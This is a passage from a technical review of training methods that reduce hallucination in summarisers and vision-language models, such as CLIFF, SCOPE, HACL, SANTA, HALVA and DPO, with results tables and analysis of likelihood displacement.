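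Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, tested the second kind of difficulty on long clinical, chemical and biomedical documents. For each training document, they made 60 false summaries by entity swaps and mask-and-fill, and used the human-written summary and five paraphrases of it as the correct ones. They trained with a loss much like CLIFF's. Only two correct and two false summaries fitted in memory at a time, so they could keep the method the same and change only how they chose those four.

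The results below show improvement over the model before this training, measured in standard deviations and averaged over the three collections. Faithfulness combines three automatic measures of how well the source supports the generated summary, and relevance measures how similar that summary is to the human-written one.

| How they chose the summaries | Faithfulness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| False ones that the model finds likely, correct ones it finds unlikely | +0.179 | −0.050 |
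| Least varied wording | +0.170 | −0.041 |
| Smallest gap in faithfulness between correct and false | +0.149 | −0.074 |
| At random | +0.128 | −0.104 |
| Largest gap in faithfulness | +0.114 | −0.166 |
| False ones that the model finds unlikely, correct ones it finds likely | +0.083 | −0.013 |

Training helped most when the model had previously tended to prefer the false summaries. Choosing such summaries had only a small advantage over choosing at random, and it came mostly from the chemistry papers. On the biomedical papers, random choice did slightly better. The smallest-gap result also supports using negatives that are nearly right. A negative can be difficult in both ways, as when "north" is changed to "south" in the magnet rationale.

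Trained chemists then marked errors in summaries of 25 chemistry papers. The model trained on likely false summaries averaged 1.90 errors per summary, down from 3.24 before that training. Its summaries ranked slightly lower for relevance, with an average place of 2.12 among three systems, compared with 2.04 for the version without that training. The reduction in errors is large, but the sample is small. Adams and colleagues didn't measure fluency.

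The gains were largest on the clinical documents, where the human-written summaries often contain claims that the source doesn't support. This may be because ordinary training teaches a model to make such claims too, which leaves more errors to correct. That explanation is uncertain, however, because the contrastive training used the same unreliable summaries as its correct examples.

Using a model's actual mistakes as negatives matches its errors more directly. In CLIFF's XSum tests, low-confidence summaries tied with mask-and-fill for BART and narrowly beat everything else for PEGASUS. A BART summariser wrote them in both cases, so PEGASUS was trained on another model's mistakes. In MixCL, dropping the model-written negatives lowered Knowledge-F1 by 0.6 points. These differences are small, and real mistakes don't seem to have a decisive advantage over good edits.

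### Later tests on larger language models

BART has about 400 million parameters. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) rebuilt CLIFF for Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using relation mask-and-fill negatives, and compared it with their own method, also called SCOPE. The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, with AlignScore (an automatic measure of how well the source supports the text) first and ROUGE-L second.

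| Collection | Ordinary training | CLIFF | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news) | 56.25 / 34.92 | 57.46 / 35.58 | 65.10 / 27.58 |
| SAMSum (chat messages) | 80.66 / 45.20 | 81.30 / 44.72 | 83.67 / 42.15 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 46.89 / 24.58 | 45.64 / 23.97 | 58.17 / 24.00 |

Across three models and three collections, CLIFF changed AlignScore by between −1.9 and +2.3 points, and raised it by 0.2 on average. Duong and colleagues suspect that methods for small models don't carry over to large ones. But CLIFF's original gain was also tiny. With the same kind of negatives on XSum, it raised QuestEval by 0.26 points for BART and 0.24 for the Llama-2 model. GPT-4 judged CLIFF's XSum summaries more faithful than ordinary ones 51% of the time and less faithful 37% of the time.

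To make its negatives, SCOPE first trains a summariser on half of the data. This summariser then writes a summary, but at random points the original model, which hasn't had this training, picks the next token without access to the source. This produces fluent text with invented details. Training on these negatives with the DPO loss raised AlignScore for all nine combinations of model and collection. Since both the negatives and the loss differ from CLIFF's, it isn't clear which of them caused the improvement.

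However, SCOPE lowered ROUGE-L on XSum by 7 points for this Llama-2 model and by nearly 12 for Mistral, from 36.25 to 24.61. Duong and colleagues attribute this to the model avoiding irrelevant content, and a summary that leaves out unsupported details should share fewer words with a reference that includes them. But worse writing could also lower ROUGE-L, and their human judges rated only faithfulness. On 125 descriptions of Wikipedia tables, the judges preferred SCOPE's 40% of the time and the ordinary model's 15%.

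SCOPE worked best when 40% to 60% of the tokens in the false text came from the untrained model. When the share was much lower, the false text was so similar to the normal output of the model being trained that training lowered the probability of both correct and false text, and the model began to repeat itself. When the share was much higher, the false text was too easy to distinguish from correct text, and training had little effect.

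Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, avoided artificial errors, arguing that they don't resemble the ones language models make. In one of their chats, Pam needs someone to collect balloons for a birthday, and Robert asks her to text him the address. The ordinary model's summary has Robert "providing the address of the store", which reverses the roles even though every word fits the chat.

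Four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters wrote about 112,000 summaries, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported spans. It found errors in 83% of the chat summaries from the smallest Llama model and 30% of those from the largest. In the faulty summaries, unsupported spans made up 8% to 43% of the tokens on average, depending on the model and collection, far more than the single word that a typical soft negative changes.

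The baseline was training on the faithful summaries alone. Adding unlikelihood training on the marked spans improved faithfulness for all four models on chats. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the GPT-4o rating rose from 4.58 to 4.75 out of 5 and AlignScore from 0.900 to 0.918. GPT-4o had also labelled the training data, so its ratings may favour models that learned its criteria for errors. AlignScore, which doesn't have that problem, also rose for every model.

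Huang and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which reverses the next-token loss on the false spans. At a very low weight this barely improved faithfulness, and at higher weights the model could no longer write coherent text. This is probably because gradient ascent keeps rewarding the model for lowering the probability of a false word that is already unlikely. Reducing that probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the gradient-ascent loss by 4.6, but the unlikelihood loss by only 0.01. Unlikelihood training still improved faithfulness at a weight of 0.7, but the main results include no measure of fluency or overlap. They also include no contrastive method, because the data has no correct replacement for each false span.

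## Contrasting images and videos with hallucinated captions

A caption describes a picture, which other networks turn into vectors before a language model receives it. Researchers who apply contrastive training to images therefore use the picture as the anchor, its caption as the positive and a falsified caption as a negative. Nearly all of them treat the falsified captions as hard negatives.

### How HACL trains the connector

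Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucination Augmented Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Large Language Model*, introduced HACL, a method of this kind for models like LLaVA. In these models, a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network (the connector) converts these into vectors that a language model can read as if they were words, and the language model writes the reply. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the language model's internal vectors, those for pictures and captions lay in separate regions, and those for correct captions were mixed in with those for false ones.

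HACL starts by prompting GPT-4 to add things the picture doesn't show to each caption, while keeping the content and length close to the original. The sample rewrites in *Appendix for Hallucination Augmented Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024) are still fairly loose. A man in a blue shirt on a beach becomes a man in a red shirt and glasses in a kitchen, and a large brown bear becomes a dog. A soft negative in SNSE-CoT would change only one of these details.

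The program then adds an end-of-text token to the picture's vectors and to each caption, and passes each sequence through the language model separately. In this type of model, a token can only use information from the tokens before it, so only the last token can summarise the whole sequence. The final layer's output for that token is the sequence's embedding.

The false caption enters the denominator of InfoNCE:

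$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \frac{f(v,t)}{f(v,t) + f(v,\tilde t\,) + \sum_{k} f(v,t_k)}$$

Here $v$ is the embedding of the picture, $t$ of its correct caption, $\tilde t$ of the false one and $t_k$ of the captions of other pictures, while $f$ scores how well two embeddings match. A second InfoNCE loss matches captions to pictures and doesn't use the false captions. The total loss is the average of these two losses plus the ordinary next-token loss. Memory limits kept the batches small (8 to 64 examples per GPU), so Jiang and colleagues also stored 16,384 embeddings in a queue to supply more negatives.

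Only the connector learns at this stage. Afterwards the model trains on instructions and answers in the usual way, with no contrastive loss.

Captions never pass through the connector, so the contrastive loss can change the embeddings of images but not those of correct or false captions. Jiang and colleagues don't discuss this consequence. Their plots show false captions further from correct ones after HACL, but that separation must come from the second stage or from the way the plots project the vectors.

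It also gives a reason to limit the push. Suppose $f$ uses cosine similarity and the frozen language model gives a correct caption and its near copy a similarity of 0.98. These are the picture's possible positions in the plane of the two captions:

| Picture's similarity to the correct caption | To the near copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |

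A gap of 0.1 only slightly lowers the picture's similarity to the correct caption, but the widest possible gap removes almost all of it. InfoNCE wouldn't produce the widest gap, because unrelated captions would then match the picture about as well as its own. But unlike BML, it would widen the gap beyond 0.1. The problem is probably milder with GPT-4's looser rewrites, which should be less similar to the original captions. Jiang and colleagues didn't test a version with a margin.

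### What the false captions add

To isolate the effect of the false captions, Jiang and colleagues also trained each model with plain contrastive learning, where the only negatives are the captions of other pictures. The models were LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 (another early open model) and LLaVA-1.5 (a stronger successor to LLaVA).

| Model and training | POPE, average F1 | MMHal-Bench, out of 6 | VQAv2 accuracy |
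|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 66.48 | 1.55 | 71.3 |
| with plain contrast | 69.23 | 1.67 | 73.0 |
| with false captions too | 78.31 | 2.08 | 73.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 47.38 | 1.39 | 65.2 |
| with plain contrast | 53.54 | 1.45 | 67.6 |
| with false captions too | 77.54 | 1.80 | 68.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.15 | 2.08 | 78.5 |
| with plain contrast | 86.31 | 2.09 | 78.7 |
| with false captions too | 87.26 | 2.13 | 79.1 |

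The false captions account for most of the improvement on POPE, adding 9.1 points for LLaVA, 24.0 for MiniGPT-4 and 0.95 for LLaVA-1.5. MiniGPT-4 gained the most even though GPT-4 rewrote only about a tenth of its training captions, a limit set to save money. On VQAv2, a test of general questions about pictures, contrastive learning without the false captions produced most of the gain for the two weaker models. So the false captions seem to reduce hallucination in particular, while matching pictures with captions helps more generally.

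LLaVA's starting F1 of 66.48 reflects no ability to tell present objects from absent ones, because the model answered "yes" more than 99% of the time in this test. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms). Half of the objects in POPE are present, so a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 66.7.

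Accuracy shows the change better. LLaVA's average accuracy rose from 50% to 79%, and its share of "yes" answers fell to 48%. Saying "no" at random half the time would give only 50% accuracy, so HACL did more than remove the yes-bias. But LLaVA now misses almost a quarter of the objects that are present.

MiniGPT-4, by contrast, answered "yes" to 44% of the questions on average, and 55% of its answers were correct, which is close to guessing. With HACL, 77% were correct.

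On MMHal-Bench, the share of replies with a hallucination fell from 76% to 62% for LLaVA, from 71% to 65% for MiniGPT-4 and from 52% to 50% for LLaVA-1.5. With 96 questions, the last of these is a difference of about two replies. LLaVA improved most on questions that assume something absent from the picture, where its score rose from 0 to 2.01, but it got slightly worse on questions about the surroundings. (The abstract reports gains of 34.66% for MiniGPT-4 and 29.5% for LLaVA, but the scores in the table give 29% for MiniGPT-4 and 34% for LLaVA, so the two were probably swapped.)

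The models kept their general ability. All three improved on all five question-answering tests, by 0.5 to 3.7 points. On four broader benchmarks, the only declines were 0.3 points for MiniGPT-4 on one and 0.1 points for LLaVA-1.5 on another.

### Why LLaVA-1.5 gains so little

LLaVA-1.5 made few of the hallucinations that POPE measures, so HACL had little to remove. It had no yes-bias, since it said "yes" to only 41% to 43% of the questions, and when it said "yes", it was right 92% to 98% of the time. But it failed to confirm 21% of the objects that were present, and these misses made up 75% to 92% of its errors, depending on how the testers chose the absent objects. Contrasting images with captions that mention invented objects teaches a model to reject absent objects, but does much less to help it notice those that are present.

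Even the small gain is uncertain. The precision and recall that Jiang and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5 with HACL imply that it still answered "yes" to 41% to 43% of the questions, but their table lists 44% to 46%. There are also no repeated runs to show how much the scores vary by chance.

### Training the language model as well

HACL did much worse when the language model also learned during the contrastive stage. LLaVA's F1 on POPE fell from 78.31 to 63.42, below its score without HACL, and its VQAv2 accuracy fell from 73.3% to 65.0%. LLaVA-1.5 dropped from 87.26 to 68.89 on POPE and from 79.1% to 69.6% on VQAv2. Training the vision encoder along with the connector changed little. (The tick marks in the table have these two results the other way round, but the text is explicit about which part caused the collapse.)

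Jiang and colleagues suspect that poor captions and the added contrastive task disturbed the language model's representations, so that it forgot what it had learned. They didn't test training the language model at this stage without the contrastive loss, so it isn't clear how much of the damage the loss caused. But CLIFF's summaries also got worse when its contrastive loss acted directly on the decoder's outputs, as HACL's does on the language model's last layer.

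### Putting the contrast in the vision encoder

HACL normally keeps the vision encoder frozen. If the encoder's vectors don't record whether there is a cup on the table, the connector can't recover it. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) therefore trained the encoder itself in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*. LLaVA-1.5 uses the image half of CLIP as its encoder, and CLIP's original training used only in-batch negatives.

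They first built a test, OHD-Caps, in which a model must pick the correct caption for a picture from 28 candidates. GPT-4 made 21 of the false captions by adding one to three objects that weren't in the picture. A program chose these objects in the same three ways as in POPE. GPT-4 made the other six false captions by removing one or two objects. Guessing would score 3.6%, and the common ViT-B/32 version of CLIP scored 14.3%. The best of the other models, BLIP2, scored 48.7%.

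Some of these captions are still true. Removing the person from a caption about a snowboarder leaves "A snowboard glides down the mountain slope", which is incomplete but not really a hallucination. In another example, GPT-4 added "under the sky" to a caption about a barber working at the side of a street, which is presumably accurate.

Liu, Ji and colleagues then trained CLIP on 16,000 pictures with 27 edited captions each. Their loss puts the edited captions in InfoNCE's denominator and adds two margin terms:

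$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \max(0,\; m - s^{+} + s^{-}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = \max(0,\; m - s^{\text{edit}} + s^{\text{other}})$$

The scores $s$ measure how well the picture matches a caption. In $\mathcal{L}_1$, the correct caption must score higher than any wrong one by the margin $m$. In $\mathcal{L}_2$, an edited caption must score higher than the captions of other pictures, because it is still partly right. Of these image methods, this comes closest to treating false captions as soft negatives. $\mathcal{L}_2$ sets a lower limit on the gap between the edited caption and unrelated ones, whereas BML sets an upper limit on the gap to the correct caption.

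Both margins are 2, which is hard to interpret. Cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so if the margins apply to raw cosine similarities, the two loss terms would in practice never reach zero. CLIP usually multiplies its similarities by about 100, and on that scale a margin of 2 is a difference of only 0.02 in cosine similarity.

| Loss | Correct choices on OHD-Caps |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 14.3% |
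| InfoNCE with edited captions | 80.1% |
| plus $\mathcal{L}_1$ | 80.5% |
| plus $\mathcal{L}_2$ | 81.6% |
| plus both | 82.5% |

InfoNCE with the edited captions produced nearly all of the improvement. Keeping edited captions closer than unrelated ones added 1.5 points on its own, or about 22 of the 1,500 test pictures, so this softer treatment helps at most a little.

The jump from 14.3% to 82.5% probably overstates how much better CLIP became at recognising objects. GPT-4 edited the captions for both training and testing with the same prompts, so CLIP may have learned to recognise GPT-4's edits. A larger CLIP also improved suspiciously fast, from about 20% to 60% with only 160 training pictures. The trained model did about as well on pictures with unfamiliar kinds of objects (82.0%), but GPT-4 had edited those captions too.

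A fairer test of the new encoder is to use it in LLaVA-1.5. Liu, Ji and colleagues trained the model from scratch with each encoder and asked both versions POPE questions about three collections of pictures.

| Pictures | F1, original encoder | F1, new encoder | "Yes" answers, original | "Yes" answers, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 86.4 | 87.9 | 56.5% | 46.9% |
| Flickr30K | 79.2 | 82.7 | 73.1% | 56.8% |
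| NoCaps | 80.2 | 82.0 | 66.0% | 52.7% |

The improvement was largest on Flickr30K, where the yes-bias was worst, much as with HACL. It was smaller when the model wrote descriptions. The share of COCO descriptions with an invented object fell only from 56.4% to 55.0%, and on another benchmark, AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 35.4% to 31.7%. The descriptions didn't get shorter, so the model wasn't avoiding errors by writing less.

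General question answering hardly changed, but CLIP lost some of its ability to classify pictures. The larger version's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 72.8% on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures of everyday objects, and from 52.4% to 43.6% on traffic signs. Its accuracy on satellite images rose from 61.4% to 67.3%.

*Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See* (2025) challenges the assumption that a weak encoder is the main cause of hallucinated objects. It reports that better selection of pretraining data was enough to raise POPE accuracy by 4.9%.

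### Letting the model supply the false captions

The errors in GPT-4's false captions may differ from those of the model being trained. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) takes the negatives from the model itself. Its method, SANTA, is for video, where a model can invent actions as well as objects.

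The program lists the objects and actions in a video's correct caption, along with synonyms and broader terms, such as "person" for "child". The model then describes the video without the listed words, using the most probable allowed word at each step. Suppose a model describing a surfer gives "surfboard" a probability of 0.6, "board" 0.2, "skateboard" 0.1 and all other words 0.1 in total. If the first two are forbidden, it writes "skateboard". The program repeats this during training, so the negatives change along with the model.

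This constrained decoding can force an error that the model would almost never make, such as when the model gives the correct words 99.9% of the probability. A forced word may also be true, if it names something in the video that the caption doesn't mention. Chang and colleagues reduce this risk by using detailed captions, which average 318 words. The negatives this decoding produces are new descriptions rather than near copies, so they are even further from soft negatives than GPT-4's rewrites.

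SANTA uses the false captions in three contrastive losses. The first matches whole videos with whole captions, as HACL does with pictures. The second matches each object with the phrase that names it, using software that tracks the object across frames and cuts it out. The third matches each action with the verb that names it. A small attention network combines the vectors of the two objects involved, such as a surfer and a surfboard, into a vector that should match the verb "stand". The model also keeps training on the next-token loss.

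Chang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, LLaVA-Video, on about 43,000 videos and compared SANTA with ordinary fine-tuning and HACL on the same data. The table shows results for captions that describe a video's overall content.

| Training | Objects not in the reference | Object F1 | Actions not in the reference | Action F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 29.5 | 76.5% | 27.5 |
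| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.0% | 35.8 | 67.6% | 27.1 |
| HACL | 70.0% | 38.4 | 65.2% | 32.2 |
| SANTA | 69.6% | 39.7 | 64.5% | 34.0 |

The percentages are high partly because this score requires exact words and counts synonyms as errors. F1 also rises when a model mentions more of what is in the reference. Most of the drop in unsupported objects came from fine-tuning on good captions, without contrastive learning. SANTA beat HACL by only 0.4 points on that measure, and HACL hallucinated fewer objects and actions than SANTA in captions of the background. SANTA had the better F1 for those captions because it covered more of the reference.

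Removing parts of SANTA shows how little the false captions contributed. These scores are averages over three kinds of caption.

| Version | Object F1 | Action F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole videos and captions only | 34.8 | 25.5 |
| plus matching of objects | 36.7 | 28.9 |
| plus matching of actions | 37.0 | 29.9 |
| plus false captions | 37.9 | 30.0 |

Matching objects and actions with their phrases raised the scores by 2.2 and 4.4 points, while the false captions added 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.9 and 0.4 on a second score that accepts synonyms. Making the object detector less reliable lowered the scores about as much as leaving out the false captions. The small gains from the false captions are similar to HACL's gains on LLaVA-1.5 but very different from its gains on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. On a stronger base model, Qwen2.5-VL, SANTA lowered the object score for overall captions from 44.3 to 42.1 but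 raised it from 60.9 to 65.5 when synonyms counted.

SANTA also reduced general ability. On VideoMME, a test of multiple-choice questions about videos with subtitles, LLaVA-Video scored 68.3% before training, 65.6% with SANTA and 62.9% with HACL. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score much further, to 45.2%. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop to training on captions without questions, but that doesn't explain why adding a contrastive loss to the same captions prevented most of it. But on a test of hallucinations in video questions, SANTA improved the original model's score from 83.7% to 86.1%.

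### Another model's errors or its own

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that training a model on errors someone else inserted is unlikely to help, because it neither finds nor suppresses the model's own errors.

A made-up example shows how this could happen when a loss acts on word probabilities. A picture shows two dogs, and the model gives "three" a probability of 0.50, "two" 0.30, and "five", the word in GPT-4's false caption, 0.01. If training removes "five" completely and the other words share its probability in proportion to their own, "three" rises to 0.505 and "two" to 0.303, so the model's real error becomes slightly more likely and its lead over the correct word grows slightly.

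Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*. After one training step on text the model didn't generate, its most probable wrong word still leads the correct words by at least as much as before. But the proof doesn't cover the correct word in the training example itself, which in the dog picture is the crucial word, "two".

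Comparisons between published methods favour training on a model's own errors over training on inserted ones. Yu, Xu and colleagues report that 34.7% of responses from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER contained a hallucination before additional training, compared with 28.6% after POVID, which trains on inserted errors, and 16.2% after RLAIF-V, which uses only the model's own answers. However, these methods also differ in where the correct answers come from and how much data they use.

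Yu, Xu and colleagues' own experiment doesn't settle the question either. When they replaced the model's own correct answers with answers from a dataset, the share of MMHal-Bench replies with a hallucination rose from 34% to 48%. The wrong answers came from the model in both cases, so the experiment tests only the source of the correct answers.

SANTA provides the most direct comparison between a model's own errors and written ones. Chang and colleagues replaced its negatives with captions written by GPT-4o, following HACL's prompt, and kept everything else the same. The model's own errors worked better for both objects and actions. They show this only in a chart, but the earlier table bounds the difference. If GPT-4o's captions were any better than having no false captions, the advantage of the model's own errors was less than 0.9 points for objects and 0.1 for actions. In the summarisation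 experiments, real mistakes also had no decisive advantage over good edits.

The argument about word probabilities doesn't apply directly to HACL or SANTA, whose contrastive losses compare embeddings. A false caption about five dogs can still train HACL's connector to convey the number of dogs, even if the model would never have written "five".

### Changing the picture instead of the caption

*HNC* gives another example of a false caption that a model can reject without using the picture. The caption describes several sofas in a living room, where there is usually one. GPT-4's rewrites may have the same weakness. The HACL, OHD-Caps and SANTA experiments don't test models with blank pictures, a control that *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) uses.

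Some newer methods vary the images or videos. *OViP* (2025) collects a model's wrong answers during training and generates pictures that match them. *CounterVid* (2026) has a multimodal model look at the first frame of a video and propose other actions that could plausibly follow. It discards actions that are implausible or too similar to each other, then generates videos of the rest. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) makes tiny changes to a picture until the model gives the opposite answer about an object, then trains the model on both the original and the altered picture. When two pictures share the same question, the model can't use the wording alone to tell which one it is looking at.

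## Contrasting token probabilities and the risk to fluent text

Contrasting embeddings changes a model's output only indirectly. A loss can act on the output directly by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to a correct text and a false one. Like unlikelihood training, however, such a loss also affects the words that the two texts share, which can make the model's text less fluent.

### How HALVA trains on false phrases

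Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, compare only the phrases that differ and call the resulting models HALVA.

Gemini Vision Pro first writes correct descriptions of pictures from Visual Genome, a collection with labelled objects. Some of the phrases are then replaced, so that "a young man in a white shirt" becomes "a young woman in a black dress". Some replacements come from a list of things that often appear together in pictures, and a language model suggests others. Yes/no questions are also taken from an existing dataset and their answers flipped. This gives about 21,500 pairs of responses.

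The false texts keep the structure of the correct ones, but they are hard negatives, because the loss on them has no margin. For $N$ changed phrases it is

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \frac{P(c_i)}{P(c_i)+P(h_i)}$$

Here $c_i$ is the correct phrase and $h_i$ is the false one. $P$ is the product of the probabilities of the phrase's tokens, each conditioned on the picture, the question and the earlier words in the same text. In the magnet example, with "north" at 0.45 and "south" at 0.50, the loss is 0.75. If training moves these probabilities to 0.90 and 0.05, the loss falls to 0.05. The loss doesn't include the probabilities of the words the two texts share.

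However, the loss depends only on the ratio. Probabilities of 0.09 and 0.005 would give the same 0.05, although the model would then write some third word over 90% of the time. HALVA therefore has a second term that holds the model near its starting point:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \sum_{j} \pi_{\text{ref}}(t_j)\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(t_j) - \log \pi_\theta(t_j)\big]$$

The $t_j$ are the tokens of a correct response, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of that model from before training. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_a + \alpha\mathcal{L}_d$, with $\alpha = 0.4$ for the 7-billion-parameter model.

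Sarkar and colleagues call the second term a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A full KL divergence covers every word the model could have written at each position, but the paper's formula covers only the word in the correct response. Taken literally, the formula is next-token training on correct text, weighted by the original model's confidence.

HALVA trains only the language model, through small add-on matrices (LoRA), and keeps the vision encoder and the connector frozen. HACL did the reverse, and its results collapsed when it also trained the language model. HALVA's training makes one pass through the data and takes at most three hours on four GPUs.

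Sarkar and colleagues tested the KL term by varying its weight. At 0.01 the model moved far from its starting point, and higher weights kept it closer. Their plot shows distance from the original model and the phrase loss but no benchmark scores, so it doesn't show how much general ability the term protects. The evidence for that is indirect. Two earlier methods, HA-DPO and EOS, moved the same LLaVA-1.5 model much further from its starting point and did worse on general tests.

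### What HALVA improved

These are the results on AMBER, before and after training. Coverage is the share of the objects in a picture that the description mentions.

| Model | Descriptions with a hallucination | Coverage | F1 on yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 36.4% → 32.2% | 51.0% → 53.0% | 74.7 → 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 30.5% → 30.4% | 51.9% → 52.6% | 73.1 → 86.5 |
| VILA-1.5, 13B | 56.1% → 54.2% | 63.3% → 63.9% | 82.2 → 87.9 |

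HALVA helped much more with yes/no questions than with descriptions. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, F1 on yes/no questions rose by 13.4 points, while the hallucination rate in descriptions hardly changed. The flipped yes/no answers in the training data may explain part of this difference, since the test uses the same format.

EOS cut the smaller model's hallucination rate much further, to 22.7%, but its coverage fell to 49.1%. HA-DPO also reduced coverage, to 49.8%.

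On CHAIR, another test of descriptions, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.0% to 41.4%. The descriptions also became 8% shorter, which left fewer chances for mistakes. But shorter descriptions don't fully explain the drop, because the share of mentioned objects that were invented also fell, from 15.4% to 11.7%. On MMHal-Bench, the share of this model's replies with a hallucination stayed at 54%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, it fell from 50% to 45%, a difference of about five replies.

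The three models kept their general ability. Their accuracy on VQAv2 didn't change, and their accuracy on TextVQA, which tests reading text in pictures, changed by at most 0.2 points. HA-DPO lost 0.9 points on VQAv2 and 1.6 on TextVQA, while EOS lost 0.9 and 3.1. None of the tests measures fluency.

### DPO also rewards a gap

HA-DPO uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) describes as a dominant approach to multimodal hallucination. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score well with it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) replaced both steps with one loss on pairs of texts. For a correct text $y^+$ and a false text $y^-$,

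$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big), \qquad r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is often 0.1. The implicit reward $r(y)$ is positive if the text $y$ has become more probable since training began.

HALVA's phrase loss is the same expression with $\beta = 1$, no reference model and only the changed phrases. Both losses depend on the gap between the two texts, and neither requires the correct text to become more probable. They also keep falling as the gap widens, whereas BML has an upper bound.

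A made-up example shows the consequence. Suppose a model gives the correct magnet rationale a probability of 0.30, its near copy 0.20, and all other texts 0.50 together. (Real texts of this length have far smaller probabilities.)

| | Correct | False | All other texts | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.585 |
| Outcome B | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.585 |

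In both outcomes the correct text is 15 times as probable as the false one, up from 1.5 times, so DPO scores the two outcomes equally. But in outcome B the model has become half as likely to write the correct text, and most of the probability has gone to texts not covered by the training.

### Where the lost probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this fall in the correct text's probability "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the probability moves to texts that are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

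They showed that it happens even when training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When the small model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They attribute this to training moving the model's internal state along the difference between its stored vectors for "No" and "Never". Subtracting one vector from the other largely cancels the negative meaning the two words share, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

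Soft negatives differ from that pair because their meaning is wrong. Training the model to prefer "Yes" to "No" is a closer comparison. The probability of "Yes" still fell from 0.96 to 0.27, but the only tokens that gained notably were variants of the same word, such as lowercase "yes". This is reassuring for one-word answers, but it is weak evidence about long texts that share most of their words.

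Displacement can do damage in longer texts. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The model's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

### Why near copies are most exposed

Pal and colleagues (2024), in the paper that introduced the DPO-Positive loss, had already noticed that the correct text loses probability when the two texts in a pair differ by few edits. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out why. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two texts' log-probabilities, which are the directions that would raise each one fastest. After a small DPO step,

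$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx C\big(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big)$$

where $C$ is positive. The first term raises the correct text. The second lowers it, because pushing down the false text also pushes down whatever the two have in common. The correct text loses probability when the overlap $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ is larger than $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$.

For texts that differ in one word, Yuan and colleagues split the change by position:

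- The words before the edit don't change, because the two pushes on them cancel exactly.
- The edited word in the correct text becomes more probable, as intended.
- The shared words after the edit become less probable.

The words after the edit fall in probability because the model usually gives the ending "so they attract" a higher probability after the correct word "north" than after "south". This leaves more room to change the probabilities of those words in the false text, so training pushes them down more strongly there than it pushes them up in the correct text.

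Suppose each later word has a probability of 0.9 in the correct text and 0.8 in the false one, with only one alternative word at each position. Under the paper's approximation, each later word loses about 2% as much as the edited word gains, so about fifty shared words after the edit would cancel the benefit. The analysis treats the model's scores as directly adjustable and shared between the two texts, which exaggerates the overlap in a real network.

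Their experiment supports the prediction. They trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, always using the wrong label as the rejected answer. The correct answer became more probable when the answers were only "Positive" or "Negative". It became less probable when one more word followed the label ("Positive sentiment"), and fell further when the label was followed by "sentiment based on my judgement".

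On ordinary preference data, though, Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits didn't predict displacement. A better predictor was the similarity of the model's internal states, which they call the CHES score:

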